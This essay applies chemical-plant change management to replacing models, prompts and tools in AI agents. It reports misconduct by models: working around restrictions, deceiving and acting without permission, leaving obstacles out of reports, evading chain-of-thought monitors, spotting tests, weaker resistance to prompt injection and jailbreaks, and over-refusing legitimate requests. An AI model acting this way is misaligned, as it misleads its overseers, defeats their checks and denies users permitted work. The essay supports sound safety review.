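# Managing changes to AI agents: new models, edited harnesses and added tools

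## The parts of an agent and the practice of managing change

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model decides what to do next and the programs around it carry out the decision. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork, and often change them by moving to a newer model, rewording the standing instructions or connecting another database. The product's name and interface usually stay the same. The chemical industry developed a procedure for a similar situation, called management of change, after accidents in which alterations made sound plants dangerous. Staff identify, review, authorise and record each modification before it takes effect, so that they can find its hazards. The American rule on management of change covers chemicals and does not apply to software, but most of its questions make sense for agents too.

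### The agent and its parts

An accounts-payable agent, for example, handles a company's incoming bills. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, looks up the supplier's record and the bank details on file, and drafts a payment for a clerk to approve or reject. Microsoft sells a similar agent that, according to its *FAQ for Payables Agent*, monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches each invoice to a vendor and drafts purchase documents for a person to review. It does not post documents itself, but Microsoft says users can instruct it to create a new vendor when it cannot match an invoice to an existing one.

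The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and puts out text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, points out that a model alone has no memory between calls and cannot run anything; it can only write a request to do so. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each request), the memory, the code that selects what the model sees at each step, the permissions and the monitors. A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call to read data or to act. When the invoice arrives, the harness gives it to the model with the system prompt. The model writes a request for the supplier's record, and the harness calls the lookup tool and returns the result. The model compares the account numbers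 and writes a second request, to draft the payment.

People in the field use "scaffolding" and "harness" inconsistently. Hugging Face separates the scaffolding (instructions, tool descriptions, format) from the harness (the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop), but acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. The AI developer Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. The broad sense of "harness" suits change control better, because edits to the system prompt and to the control code then both count as changes to the harness. An agent's configuration is the exact combination of model version, settings, harness and tools running at a given time.

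A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some foreseeable conditions. In the accounts-payable agent, one hazard is a draft payment in the clerk's queue that carries a fraudster's account number, which can lead to harm when the clerk is busy. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit the harm. This agent can draft payments but cannot send them, the clerk must approve each one, and the model writes a note on the draft whenever the account number on the invoice differs from the one on file. The note looks like a feature of the harness but depends on the model. Some safeguards are outside the software. Microsoft observes that one way of setting up the mailbox makes employees the first people to look at an invoice and spot a possible fraud.

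### What the chemical rule requires

The American rule is federal regulation 29 CFR 1910.119, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces and which anyone can read in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. Paragraph (l) obliges an employer to have written procedures for managing changes to the chemicals in a hazardous process, to its technology and equipment, and to the way staff run it. Alterations to the surrounding facility fall under the paragraph too if they affect the process. Before any such change the procedures must settle five matters:

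- the technical basis for the change,
- its impact on safety and health,
- modifications to operating procedures,
- the time period the change needs,
- the authorisation it requires.

Before the process restarts, the employer must tell employees whose work is affected about the change and train them in it. The employer must also update any of the plant's technical records or operating procedures that the change makes out of date.

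The paragraph exempts only "replacements in kind", and the rule defines the term as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Swapping a worn pump for one that meets the same specification needs no review. The exemption works only because there is a specification, which the same rule requires the employer to compile, including the materials of construction, the safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and the design basis of the relief system that lets excess pressure out.

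Guidance appended to the rule defines "change" broadly. It includes new raw materials, a different catalyst, a different production rate, revisions to computer programs, and changes to alarms and interlocks (devices that block an unsafe operation). Temporary changes count too. Running the plant outside its established limits also needs review, even if nobody has replaced a part. A checklist used by an authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a hazard evaluation and approval by the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

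Paragraph (i) adds a second check, the pre-startup safety review, for modifications significant enough to alter the technical records. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the employer must confirm that construction and equipment match the design specification, that safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate, that the modification has met the requirements of paragraph (l), and that the operators' training is complete. This review covers what the fitters actually built, which may differ from the proposal examined under management of change.

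### Flixborough, 1974

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in England, killing 28 people and injuring 36 others on the site. The official account is the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of a Court of Inquiry that heard 173 witnesses. One section of the works passed cyclohexane, a liquid comparable to petrol, through six reactors in a row at 155°C and a pressure of about 8.8 kg/cm². On 27 March staff found cyclohexane leaking from a crack in the fifth reactor. Managers met the next morning and decided to remove that reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe. The section was running again by 4 am on 1 April.

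The reactors stood at descending levels, so the bypass had to bend twice. It hung between two flexible bellows that had previously linked the fifth reactor to its neighbours. The Court found that Nypro's staff checked that the pipe was wide enough for the flow and would withstand the working pressure as a straight pipe, but made no calculation for the bent shape. In that shape, the pressure pushed on the bellows with some 38 tonnes and loaded them sideways, which the manufacturer had not designed them to withstand. Retellings, including *Safety under scrutiny* (Jenson, Lawford and colleagues, 2019), often go further than the Court and say that nobody calculated anything. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody consulted the manufacturer's guide, which warned against putting two bellows out of line in one pipe without adequate support.

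The plant had a relief valve that opened at 11 kg/cm². Before restarting, the team tested the bypass for leaks at only 9 kg/cm². Calculations for the inquiry, summarised in The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, made it highly likely that the bellows would fail at 10.3 to 10.4 barg, below the valve's setting. The valve still worked, but it could no longer protect the weakest part of the system. During start-up, at least one technician used to let the pressure climb to 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² before venting the excess. The Court said this was not dangerous in the plant as designed, because the valve would open before the pressure could do damage. With the bypass in place, the same habit took the pressure above the level the team had tested. The bypass held for two months, but this showed only that it could withstand the conditions that occurred in that time.

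The Court blamed the disaster on a modification to a well-designed plant that "destroyed its integrity", and recommended that companies design, construct, test and maintain modifications to the standard of the original. It also stressed that the works engineer had left early in the year, nobody had replaced him, and no one remaining on site had the qualifications and authority to see a mechanical problem in what looked like routine plumbing. Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, another article in the same anniversary series, concludes that staff departures need managing as changes too. He traces the crack itself to an earlier alteration. Staff had sprayed a small leak with cooling water, and a nitrate-rich additive in the water had attacked the steel. Mundy thinks a review might have missed this, because recognising the problem would have taken both a chemist who knew the water and an engineer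 who knew how the steel corrodes.

### CONDEA Vista, 1998

The second accident was smaller and is closer to what happens when a company replaces a model. *Management of Change*, a 2001 bulletin from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes a plant in Baltimore that made an ingredient of detergents. The reaction needed aluminium chloride as a catalyst, which operators had long added as a powder. About three months before the accident, the plant switched to powdered aluminium, which combined with hydrogen chloride inside the reactor to form aluminium chloride, so the catalyst was still the same compound.

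The powdered aluminium was denser than the powder it replaced, and the vessel's agitator could not mix it properly, particularly because the plant had fed in too much at first. Aluminium settled at the bottom, plugged the outlet and built up as a reactive sludge.

The staff then improvised. Neither high-pressure nitrogen nor a flush with oil cleared the plug. A plant chemist found that fresh powdered aluminium did not react with water, but that the sludge did, giving off heat and gas. He and an engineer still recommended adding water, quickly and in large excess, so that it would absorb the heat. They went home once the temperature seemed stable, but the sensor they relied on was in a stagnant pipe and did not measure the process temperature. Two supervisors then agreed by telephone on a short burst of steam. The one-line written instruction did not specify that it should be short, and the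 night shift applied steam continuously. The reactor exploded within minutes, injuring four people and causing about $13 million in damage.

The steam set off the explosion, and CSB directs most of its criticism at the lack of a hazard analysis and written procedure for clearing the sludge. But the substitution caused the sludge, and how it did so is the most useful lesson chemical safety offers people who modify agents. The agitator was unchanged and unbroken, but it was adequate only for the old material. A reviewer who checked only whether the new powder yielded the right catalyst would have approved it. A substitute can do its own job properly and still stop unchanged parts from working, so a reviewer has to check what each of those parts depended on in the old component.

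The clerk in the accounts-payable agent is in the same position as the agitator. Suppose a new model drafts payments at three times the old rate. The approval step is unchanged, but the clerk has a third of the time for each draft. Or suppose the old model put its note about a changed account number on the first line, and the new one puts it in the fourth sentence of a smooth paragraph. In both cases every safeguard on the list remains, but the clerk catches fewer frauds.

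### The rule applied to an agent

Suppose the finance department proposes to put a newer, cheaper model into the agent. This is a change under the first clause of paragraph (l). Of the items the guidance names, a catalyst is the closest to a model, while computer program revisions and alarms correspond to harness code and monitors. Writers on AI assurance define change just as broadly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, retraining, refreshed data, scaffolding edits and new tools as changes that can each alter the risk and invalidate earlier evidence. AWS's advice to operators of agents, *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements*, includes prompt, tool and model changes among the kinds to classify.

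"It is newer and it costs less" gives a motive for the change but no technical basis. A technical basis would include the exact version and settings, what the present model does badly, and the reasons to expect the new one to do better on invoices. To assess the impact on safety, the reviewer does the same as with the agitator, taking each safeguard in turn and working out which assumptions about the model it relies on.

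The agent's own log may not contain the answer. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied two proposed changes to the rule that decides when an agent working at a computer's command line must stop. A log of 7,200 past episodes was not enough by itself to decide whether to approve either change. Both new rules let the agent carry on after a refusal, and the log had no record of what it would do next because it had never been in that situation under the old rule. Rerunning only the blocked episodes from saved states led to the same decisions as live testing, with half as many agent calls as a live test that the researchers sized afterwards for the comparison. The accounts-payable agent's history has the same gap. It records how the old model handled last year's fraudulent invoices, which is little evidence of what another model would have written on them.

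Operating procedures carry over fairly easily if the term means what people do, such as how the clerk reads a draft or whom the clerk telephones when account numbers differ. The system prompt is harder to classify. It reads like a procedure, so somebody in the finance department may edit it freely, but it acts as a component of the machine. It is safer to classify it as both. The time period matters when the department wants a trial, because the proposal should then include an end date and a plan for what happens on that date.

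In a plant, the authorising manager approves or refuses a change, whereas an agent's owner can also approve the change and restrict what the agent may do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a share-trading agent that receives a less thoroughly assessed model. Much of the existing evidence concerns the old model and may not apply to the new one, so the agent may still analyse securities and make recommendations but may no longer place orders. A trader with a different appetite for risk might allow simulated trades or require a person's approval. The example illustrates the scheme but does not show that it works. Still, the idea suits the accounts-payable agent well. For its first weeks, the new model could match invoices to suppliers while a clerk drafts the payments.

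The training clause refers to training people, not models. Here those people are the clerks, who should be told before the switch that the notes on their drafts will look different. The records to update are the description of the configuration, the hazard analysis and the baseline, which is the recorded behaviour of the old configuration with which later results will be compared. The pre-startup review becomes a check that the running configuration is the one the reviewers approved, with the intended model version, the permission limits loaded and the monitors switched on.

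### Where the analogy is weak

Chemical engineers had a standard and a manufacturer's guide for bellows, and the Court at Flixborough thought that reading the guide would have been enough to show the danger. No comparable document exists for a language model. Its supplier can publish test scores and recommended uses, but no list of safe operating limits lets a buyer predict which invoices it will misread. The system prompt is no substitute for a specification, because it states what the company wants the model to do rather than what the model does. Reviewers therefore have to run the model and examine its output, whereas a calculation could have revealed the fault in the Flixborough bypass.

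Running the test once is not enough either, because a model can give different answers to the same input. The variation in results between repeated runs of one unchanged configuration is its replication variance. Without knowing how large it is, nobody can tell whether a disappointing result reflects the change or ordinary variation. Chemical plants vary too, as the two uneventful months at Flixborough show, but a pressure test on a pipe gives far more consistent results than one pass through a hundred invoices.

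An operator can restore an agent's old model in minutes, far faster than anyone could have restored the fifth reactor, but switching back doesn't undo the new model's effects. A payment that a clerk has approved and the bank has sent may never be recovered. A supplier's record that the agent helped to overwrite stays overwritten, and the old model can still read any notes that the new model stored in the agent's memory.

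The ease of changing software also makes the procedure easier to bypass. Removing a reactor took a scaffold and lifting gear, and everyone on site could see it happen. Hugging Face describes changing what a deployed model sees as "just text: change a prompt and redeploy". One person can do that in a minute and tell nobody. Mundy warns that an inefficient change process tempts people to go round it, and the temptation must be stronger when the change takes a minute and the review takes a week. But an agent's owner can copy the whole system and try the change on last month's mail with the payment tool disconnected, which no plant manager can do with a reactor. Agents are harder to reason about than plants but much easier to test, so a review of an agent should rely more on trials.

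### What replacement in kind could mean for a model

The exemption for replacements in kind is the part of the rule that applies least well to agents, and the part operators will most want to use. A replacement in kind must satisfy the design specification. A supplier's new model version has the same interface as the old one and often nearly the same name, but an interface specifies only the form of the exchange, so matching it is not enough. If it were, most model upgrades would escape review. The powdered aluminium at Baltimore was not a replacement in kind either, even though it went into the same reactor to yield the same catalyst.

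One way to keep the term "replacement in kind" is to restrict it to properties that the harness enforces in code. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) reports tests of a business agent in which different models composed the answer. The parts the model wrote, such as the structured output and the references to sources, varied and sometimes fell short. The checks run in code, including those on links to sources and leakage of internal records, held whichever model wrote the text, and when a model's output was invalid the system fell back on a fixed program. For the properties enforced this way, a different model is a replacement in kind. In the accounts-payable agent, the ban on sending money without approval would qualify if the payment tool enforces it rather than the system prompt merely requesting it, but the note about a changed account number would not. The restricted term therefore covers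 the agent's permissions but not the judgement that the company installed the model to exercise.

Replacement in kind can also be defined by behaviour. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, describe an agent as a model, an external state (its persona, memory and rules) and a protocol that sets the task. They run the same agent twice to measure its replication variance, then replace only the model. The agent passes only if the difference between the models stays within the replication variance on every dimension they measure. This test is usable, and stricter than any based on version numbers, but there are three objections to it as a definition of replacement in kind. First, it compares the new model with the old one and not with a specification, so a faithful copy of a bad model passes. Second, it covers only what the testers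 chose to measure, and at Baltimore nobody would have thought to measure density. Third, the more an agent's results vary between runs, the larger the change the test allows. If the present model misses 1% of altered account numbers in one run and 4% in the next, a successor that misses two percentage points more would fall within that spread and pass, though the company would lose money by it.

Until somebody can write a specification for a model's judgement, only a narrow reading of the exemption is defensible. Reloading the same version with the same settings is a replacement in kind, and switching to any other model is a change. Not every change needs a full hazard analysis. The chemical rule's guidance accepts a checklist where the impact is minor and well understood, and regulators of nuclear plants and medical devices have their own screening tests to separate small changes from large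 ones. A good result on a behavioural test like the one Kang and colleagues propose can justify shortening the review but not skipping it, because the operator has to begin a review to get the result.

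## Replacing the model

Suppose the accounts-payable agent gets a new model but keeps its system prompt, tools, permissions and clerk. Its hazards can still change in three ways. First, the new model may have different dispositions. The old model flagged a changed account number, but the new one may leave it unflagged if the supplier's covering email explains the change. Second, the new model may be more capable or more persistent. When an invoice matched no supplier, the old model left it for the clerk, but the new one may create a supplier record, which its permissions always allowed. Third, the new model may fit badly with parts built for the old one. A monitor that searches drafts for "account number differs" will miss the change if the new model writes "bank details updated".

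Reviewers need different tests for a new model's dispositions, its persistence and its fit with the existing system. They can observe dispositions in repeated decisions on realistic cases. They can observe persistence only when something blocks the task, and a poor fit only when the new model runs with the old memory, prompts and monitors. A supplier's published scores for the bare model cover little of this.

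### One persona on three models

Kang and colleagues tried their test for model swaps on tasks where the right answer is to follow a rule. The agent's external state consisted of a persona, which described a compliance-aware office assistant for whom rules are not negotiable, and a memory. The memory recorded three occasions on which the assistant had kept to procedure under pressure, including one when a manager wanted to skip a verification step. The protocol was the task's own instructions and format.

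The 96 test items came from PACT, a benchmark of workplace decisions under pressure. The researchers used one scenario from each of 12 regulated domains, in eight versions that combined four pressure conditions (none, urgency, a manager's insistence, an argument that the rule does not apply) with two forms of instruction, one of which added an explicit order to comply. In each run, they first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it the scenario with a list of options, then challenged its choice. A separate model rated the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and checked whether the agent's final choice was labelled compliant in PACT.

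Three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, went through the items under four conditions:

- with the persona and memory,
- with both again in a fresh session, to measure replication variance,
- with neither,
- with both and an extra paragraph, which told the model that its backend had changed but its identity and values had not.

Five repeats of each item made 5,760 runs.

With the persona and memory, the agent ended on a compliant option in 93.8% of runs on GLM-5.3-Flash, 94.5% on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 97.1% on Gemma 4 31B. Repeating a configuration changed its rate by at most 0.8 points. Gemma's rate was higher than GLM's by 3.3 points and DeepSeek's by 2.5, both more than the variation between repeats. GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points, which is within that variation. The agent broke the rule in 6.2% of runs on GLM and 2.9% on Gemma, so a company that moved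 from Gemma to GLM would have roughly twice as many violations.

Asking the models in advance would not have revealed any of this. The agent's stated commitment to the policy scored at least 4 out of 5 in every run under every condition, and the averages ranged from 4.90 to 4.98. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their question was general and that a more specific one might have distinguished the models. But a busy operator would probably ask a new model a similarly general question, and every candidate would pass.

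The persona and memory had very different effects on the three models:

| Model | Compliance without persona and memory | Compliance with them | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | about 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 (−2.9 to +2.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | about 93.3% | 94.5% | +1.2 (−2.1 to +4.8) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.2% | 97.1% | +5.8 (+3.3 to +8.7) |

With the persona and memory added, Gemma went from the least compliant of the three models to the most compliant. Its gain was largest, at 10 points, when someone argued that the rule did not apply. The researchers suggest that the remembered refusals may have helped there, though they call the breakdown by pressure type exploratory. The extra paragraph about the changed backend made no significant difference for any model.

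A company that developed this persona on Gemma could reasonably list it as a safeguard, since it cut violations on that model by about two-thirds. If the company moved to GLM, the same text would prevent almost nothing. The agitator at Baltimore was likewise still in place but of little use as a safeguard after the plant changed its powder.

The differences between models are less certain than the persona's effect. The interval for the difference between DeepSeek and Gemma runs from 0.1 to 5.3 points, which barely excludes zero, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. A standard correction for three pairs would widen each interval by roughly a fifth. The DeepSeek–Gemma interval would then include zero, and the GLM–Gemma interval, 0.7 to 6.2 before correction, would only just exclude it. The variation between repeated runs is also uncertain. GLM's two identical sets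 of runs differed by 0.5 points, but the interval for that difference reaches 3.4. The persona's effect on Gemma would comfortably survive the same correction.

There were also only 12 scenarios, and a different 12 might rank the models differently. The separate model could not classify 80 of the runs, 60 of them GLM's, but counting all 60 as compliant would raise GLM's rate by only a few tenths of a point. Multiple-choice tasks probably understate the differences between models, because agents that act freely can also differ in how they carry out a decision. The similar totals for GLM and DeepSeek do not make the two interchangeable, since they may have failed on different cases.

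### Persistence against old safeguards

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When a restriction blocked its task, the model often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

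Those restrictions had worked well enough with earlier models, which tended to give up when a restriction blocked them. That record is little evidence of how the restrictions would hold up against a model that tries again, just as the Flixborough bypass's two months without failure were little evidence of how it would hold up under harsher conditions.

OpenAI's account also qualifies the idea that properties enforced in code survive a change of model. A permission limit survives if the code does what its author intended in every case. If the code has a gap, the old model may never have found it, and the hazard analysis will then list a safeguard that worked only because the gap went unused. In the accounts-payable agent, the payment tool blocks sending money without approval. It is worth trying again to defeat that block whenever the new model is markedly more capable, even though nobody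 has edited the tool.

OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had observed. It argues that tests are most useful when they resemble real use in the type and length of task, and reports that improvement on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in deployment. It had also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so it trained this model to retain them.

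The company also changed its monitoring. Many controls for AI assistants judge one action at a time, but a long series of individually acceptable actions can lead to an outcome no user would approve. The new monitor follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published. OpenAI gives no counts and assessed the results itself, and it notes that the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. Its statement that its standard tests missed the problem is the easiest to believe,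 because it reflects badly on the company.

An operator can look for the same problem on a small scale by including tasks that the accounts-payable agent cannot finish within its limits. A persistent model would look excellent in ordinary trials, which would use invoices that the agent can process. The tester could instead switch off the supplier lookup, or send an invoice for a supplier that does not exist, and see whether the model reports the obstacle, guesses, or finds another route. If the old model stopped at the obstacle and the new one does not, the clerk has lost a safeguard that probably nobody had written down.

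### GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor that failed its tests

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays the Wall Street Journal's account, which is based on an interview with OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or had not done. It also carried out tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

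Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was nonetheless better at complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before the work is complete. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An operator who measured only how many invoices the agent completed would have recorded the new version as a success and might have relaxed the review.

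OpenAI said it would look for the cause of the regression. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it also intended to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and to use further training that rewards the correct behaviour. If the fault lies in the later training, two models built on the same base can differ in the tendencies that matter to an agent's owner, and neither a shared base nor a small change in version number is a reason to skip the tests. None of these reports includes test results, so outsiders cannot judge how large the regression was.

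Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better professional work at lower cost, which is why a finance department would want it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that measure agents' work. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

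That omission is a separate hazard for a clerk who reads the agent's notes. If the agent could not open the supplier's record and the note does not mention it, the draft looks as though the agent checked the account number, and the clerk decides whether to approve it without knowing that no check took place.

### Memory written by the old model

Kang and colleagues wrote their agent's memory themselves and gave every model the same copy. In a working agent the old model has often written the memory, and its successor inherits it. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, compared four ways of storing an agent's history:

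- the full transcript, which the model rereads for every question,
- the transcript cut into chunks, with a search that fetches the eight closest to the question,
- notes, in which a model summarises the history in its own words within a size limit,
- records with fixed fields, which a model fills in from the history.

They scripted 48 histories and wrote 160 questions for each, on plain facts, changes over time, contradictions and connections between events. The names and answers were random codes, so a model could not know them from training, and a program could score the answers exactly. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each wrote a set of notes and a set of records. Each then answered the questions from its own memory and from the other model's. This separates the effect of inheriting a memory from the general ability of the model reading it.

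| Memory | Model answering | Accuracy with its own memory | Accuracy with the other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Accuracy barely changed when the models inherited each other's fixed records. Llama gained 9.9 points by inheriting Qwen's notes, while Qwen lost 13.3 by inheriting Llama's. Goyal and Ray also express this as retained performance, which is a model's accuracy with inherited memory divided by its accuracy with its own. Based on the averages in the table, retained performance is about 0.72 for Qwen and 1.26 for Llama.

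An operator would also compare the agent's scores before and after the upgrade. Llama with its own notes scored 37.6%. Replacing it with Qwen, which reads transcripts, chunks and records more accurately, while keeping Llama's notes makes the agent slightly worse, at 33.9%. Moving from Qwen to Llama leaves the score almost unchanged, at 47.5% against 47.2%, because Llama, though the weaker reader, then works from Qwen's better notes.

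Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray recorded four predictions, each with a threshold of five points. They predicted that notes would lose accuracy after a swap and would do worse than the fixed records. Averaged over both directions, the results supported neither prediction, because the gain in one direction cancelled the loss in the other. A company migrates in only one direction at a time, so this average hides the change it would see. The other two predictions, about repair and search, held.

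Most of the damage to the notes happened when the model wrote them. In an early calibration, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence that the questions needed and Llama's kept 64.5%, although Llama's were longer. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style did not help. Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites, which could be a serious problem for an agent that handles bank details.

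Repair depended on whether the original history still existed. The target was 90% of the accuracy the new model would reach with its own notes. Neither model reached that target for any of the 48 histories when it worked only from the inherited notes. With the original transcript, Qwen reached it for 34 histories, at a typical cost of about 76 cents each. Llama reached it for none, because every attempt hit the output length limit before finishing. Goyal and Ray therefore recommend keeping the source history under restricted access, where privacy rules allow, and testing beforehand whether the chosen model can rebuild the notes.

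The search index needs separate treatment. An embedding model makes text searchable by turning each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that marks a position in an abstract space. The search turns the question into a vector too and fetches the closest chunks. Two embedding models put the same text in different places, so the distance between a question embedded by the new model and a chunk embedded by the old one is not a reliable guide to relevance. Replacing only the language model does not affect the index, but companies often upgrade both models together, and a large store takes time to convert.

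Goyal and Ray upgraded an embedding model from one version to the next. Accuracy was 42.6% with the old index, 47.5% with half the chunks converted and 54.5% with all of them converted, so the partial migration missed nearly 60% of the possible gain. It produced no error, because both versions produce vectors of the same length and the database accepts either. The safe method is to build the new index separately, test it and switch over when it is complete. In this experiment, the conversion cost about 1.3 cents per history.

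The two language models were small, the histories were artificial, and the fixed fields were tailored to the questions. Larger models may write more complete notes, and a real company's history will contain facts that nobody thought to create a field for. The size of these shifts is therefore a poor guide to how much another agent would change. The need to convert the whole index applies more generally, because it comes from how vector search works.

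The accounts-payable agent's memory might contain the sentence "Supplier changed banks in March, confirmed". The old model may have had access to the conversation showing that the clerk confirmed the change by telephone with a known contact. The new model has only the word "confirmed", which could refer to the supplier's own email. Recording the account number, the date, the person who confirmed the change and the method in separate fields would remove the ambiguity, and is probably worth doing before the model changes.

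### Monitors and prompts made for the old model

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and developers use monitors that read it for signs of misconduct. How well such a monitor works depends heavily on the model. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed the model to do so. It also says that Astra is less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* calls this combination the central tension of the release, since a model can behave better in evaluations and become harder to monitor.

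A hazard analysis should treat how often the model misbehaves separately from how often the monitor misses it, because the amount of undetected harm depends on both. To take invented numbers, if a new model misbehaves half as often but the monitor misses three times as large a share of the cases, undetected misbehaviour rises by half. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

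A new model can also undermine the evaluations. Apollo, an outside evaluator quoted in the AI news publication Transformer, found GPT-6 Astra more aware of being tested. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment in either direction. An operator whose new model scores better on last year's test set faces the same doubt. Using cases from real mail that don't look artificial should reduce that doubt, though nobody can be sure by how much.

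Existing prompts and filters may also not suit a new model. In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, Zang describes a customer's agent that moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Its resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, fell from 94% to 71%. Zang attributes the drop to the newer model following instructions more literally, including those inside retrieved documents. The remedy was an output filter, stricter limits on tool calls and a new system prompt. Zang works for Promptfoo, which sells tools for testing agents, and gives neither the number of cases nor any means of checking the result. The explanation is still plausible. An accounts-payable agent, for example, constantly reads documents from strangers, so a model that follows instructions more faithfully improves it only if the model can tell whose instructions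 they are.

A harness may supply an amount of text that suits one model but not its replacement. All Things How, a technology site, reports a test in which models had to retrieve eight items from a text of 256,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost 33 points lower than Opus 4.6. An agent that gives the model a supplier's whole correspondence relies on this ability, but the drop would hardly affect an agent that supplies a single invoice.

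### Regressions and improvements in successive models

For a major release, developers usually publish a system card, a document that reports their tests of the model's abilities and safety. The results for 2026 models include both improvements and regressions from one version to the next.

Anthropic's models have recently become much more resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases and against its successor, Opus 5, in 2.0%. None of 129 attack scenarios against Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded. That is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, it would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

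Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 also resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, engages in less risky behaviour on its own initiative and scores better on most other measures of alignment. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the new model refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. A company could see more refusals of legitimate requests as a fault. If the accounts-payable agent began to refuse invoices that merely looked suspicious, the clerk would have to process them by hand and might rush.

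The regressions are just as specific. On OpenAI's own test of prompt injection, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 97.1%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 99.8% and GPT-5.5 96.3%, according to system card figures cited in thezvi's *GPT 5.5*. The failure rate therefore rose from 2 in 1,000 with GPT-5.4 Thinking to 37 in 1,000 with GPT-5.5. The blogger thinks 99.8% is too high for a realistic test, so the true gap could be smaller or larger, but an operator relying on GPT-5.4 Thinking would have been wrong to assume that GPT-5.5 was at least as good.

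The blogger cozypet reads Anthropic's system card as reporting that Opus 4.8 resisted prompt injection less well than Opus 4.7 when tested without additional safeguards. cozypet credits the harness with keeping production agents safe. If that is right, a company that used the model with its own harness, and without Anthropic's protections, was exposed to the full regression. GPT-6.2 Astra's system card mentions a comparable problem, regressions in resistance to jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's refusals). OpenAI adjusted the model's refusal boundaries in response.

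Published results therefore depend on the configuration as well as the model. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic notes that the model handled harmful requests better on the Claude website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. Most companies build agents on the programming interface and write their own system prompts, so the website's figures do not describe their agents.

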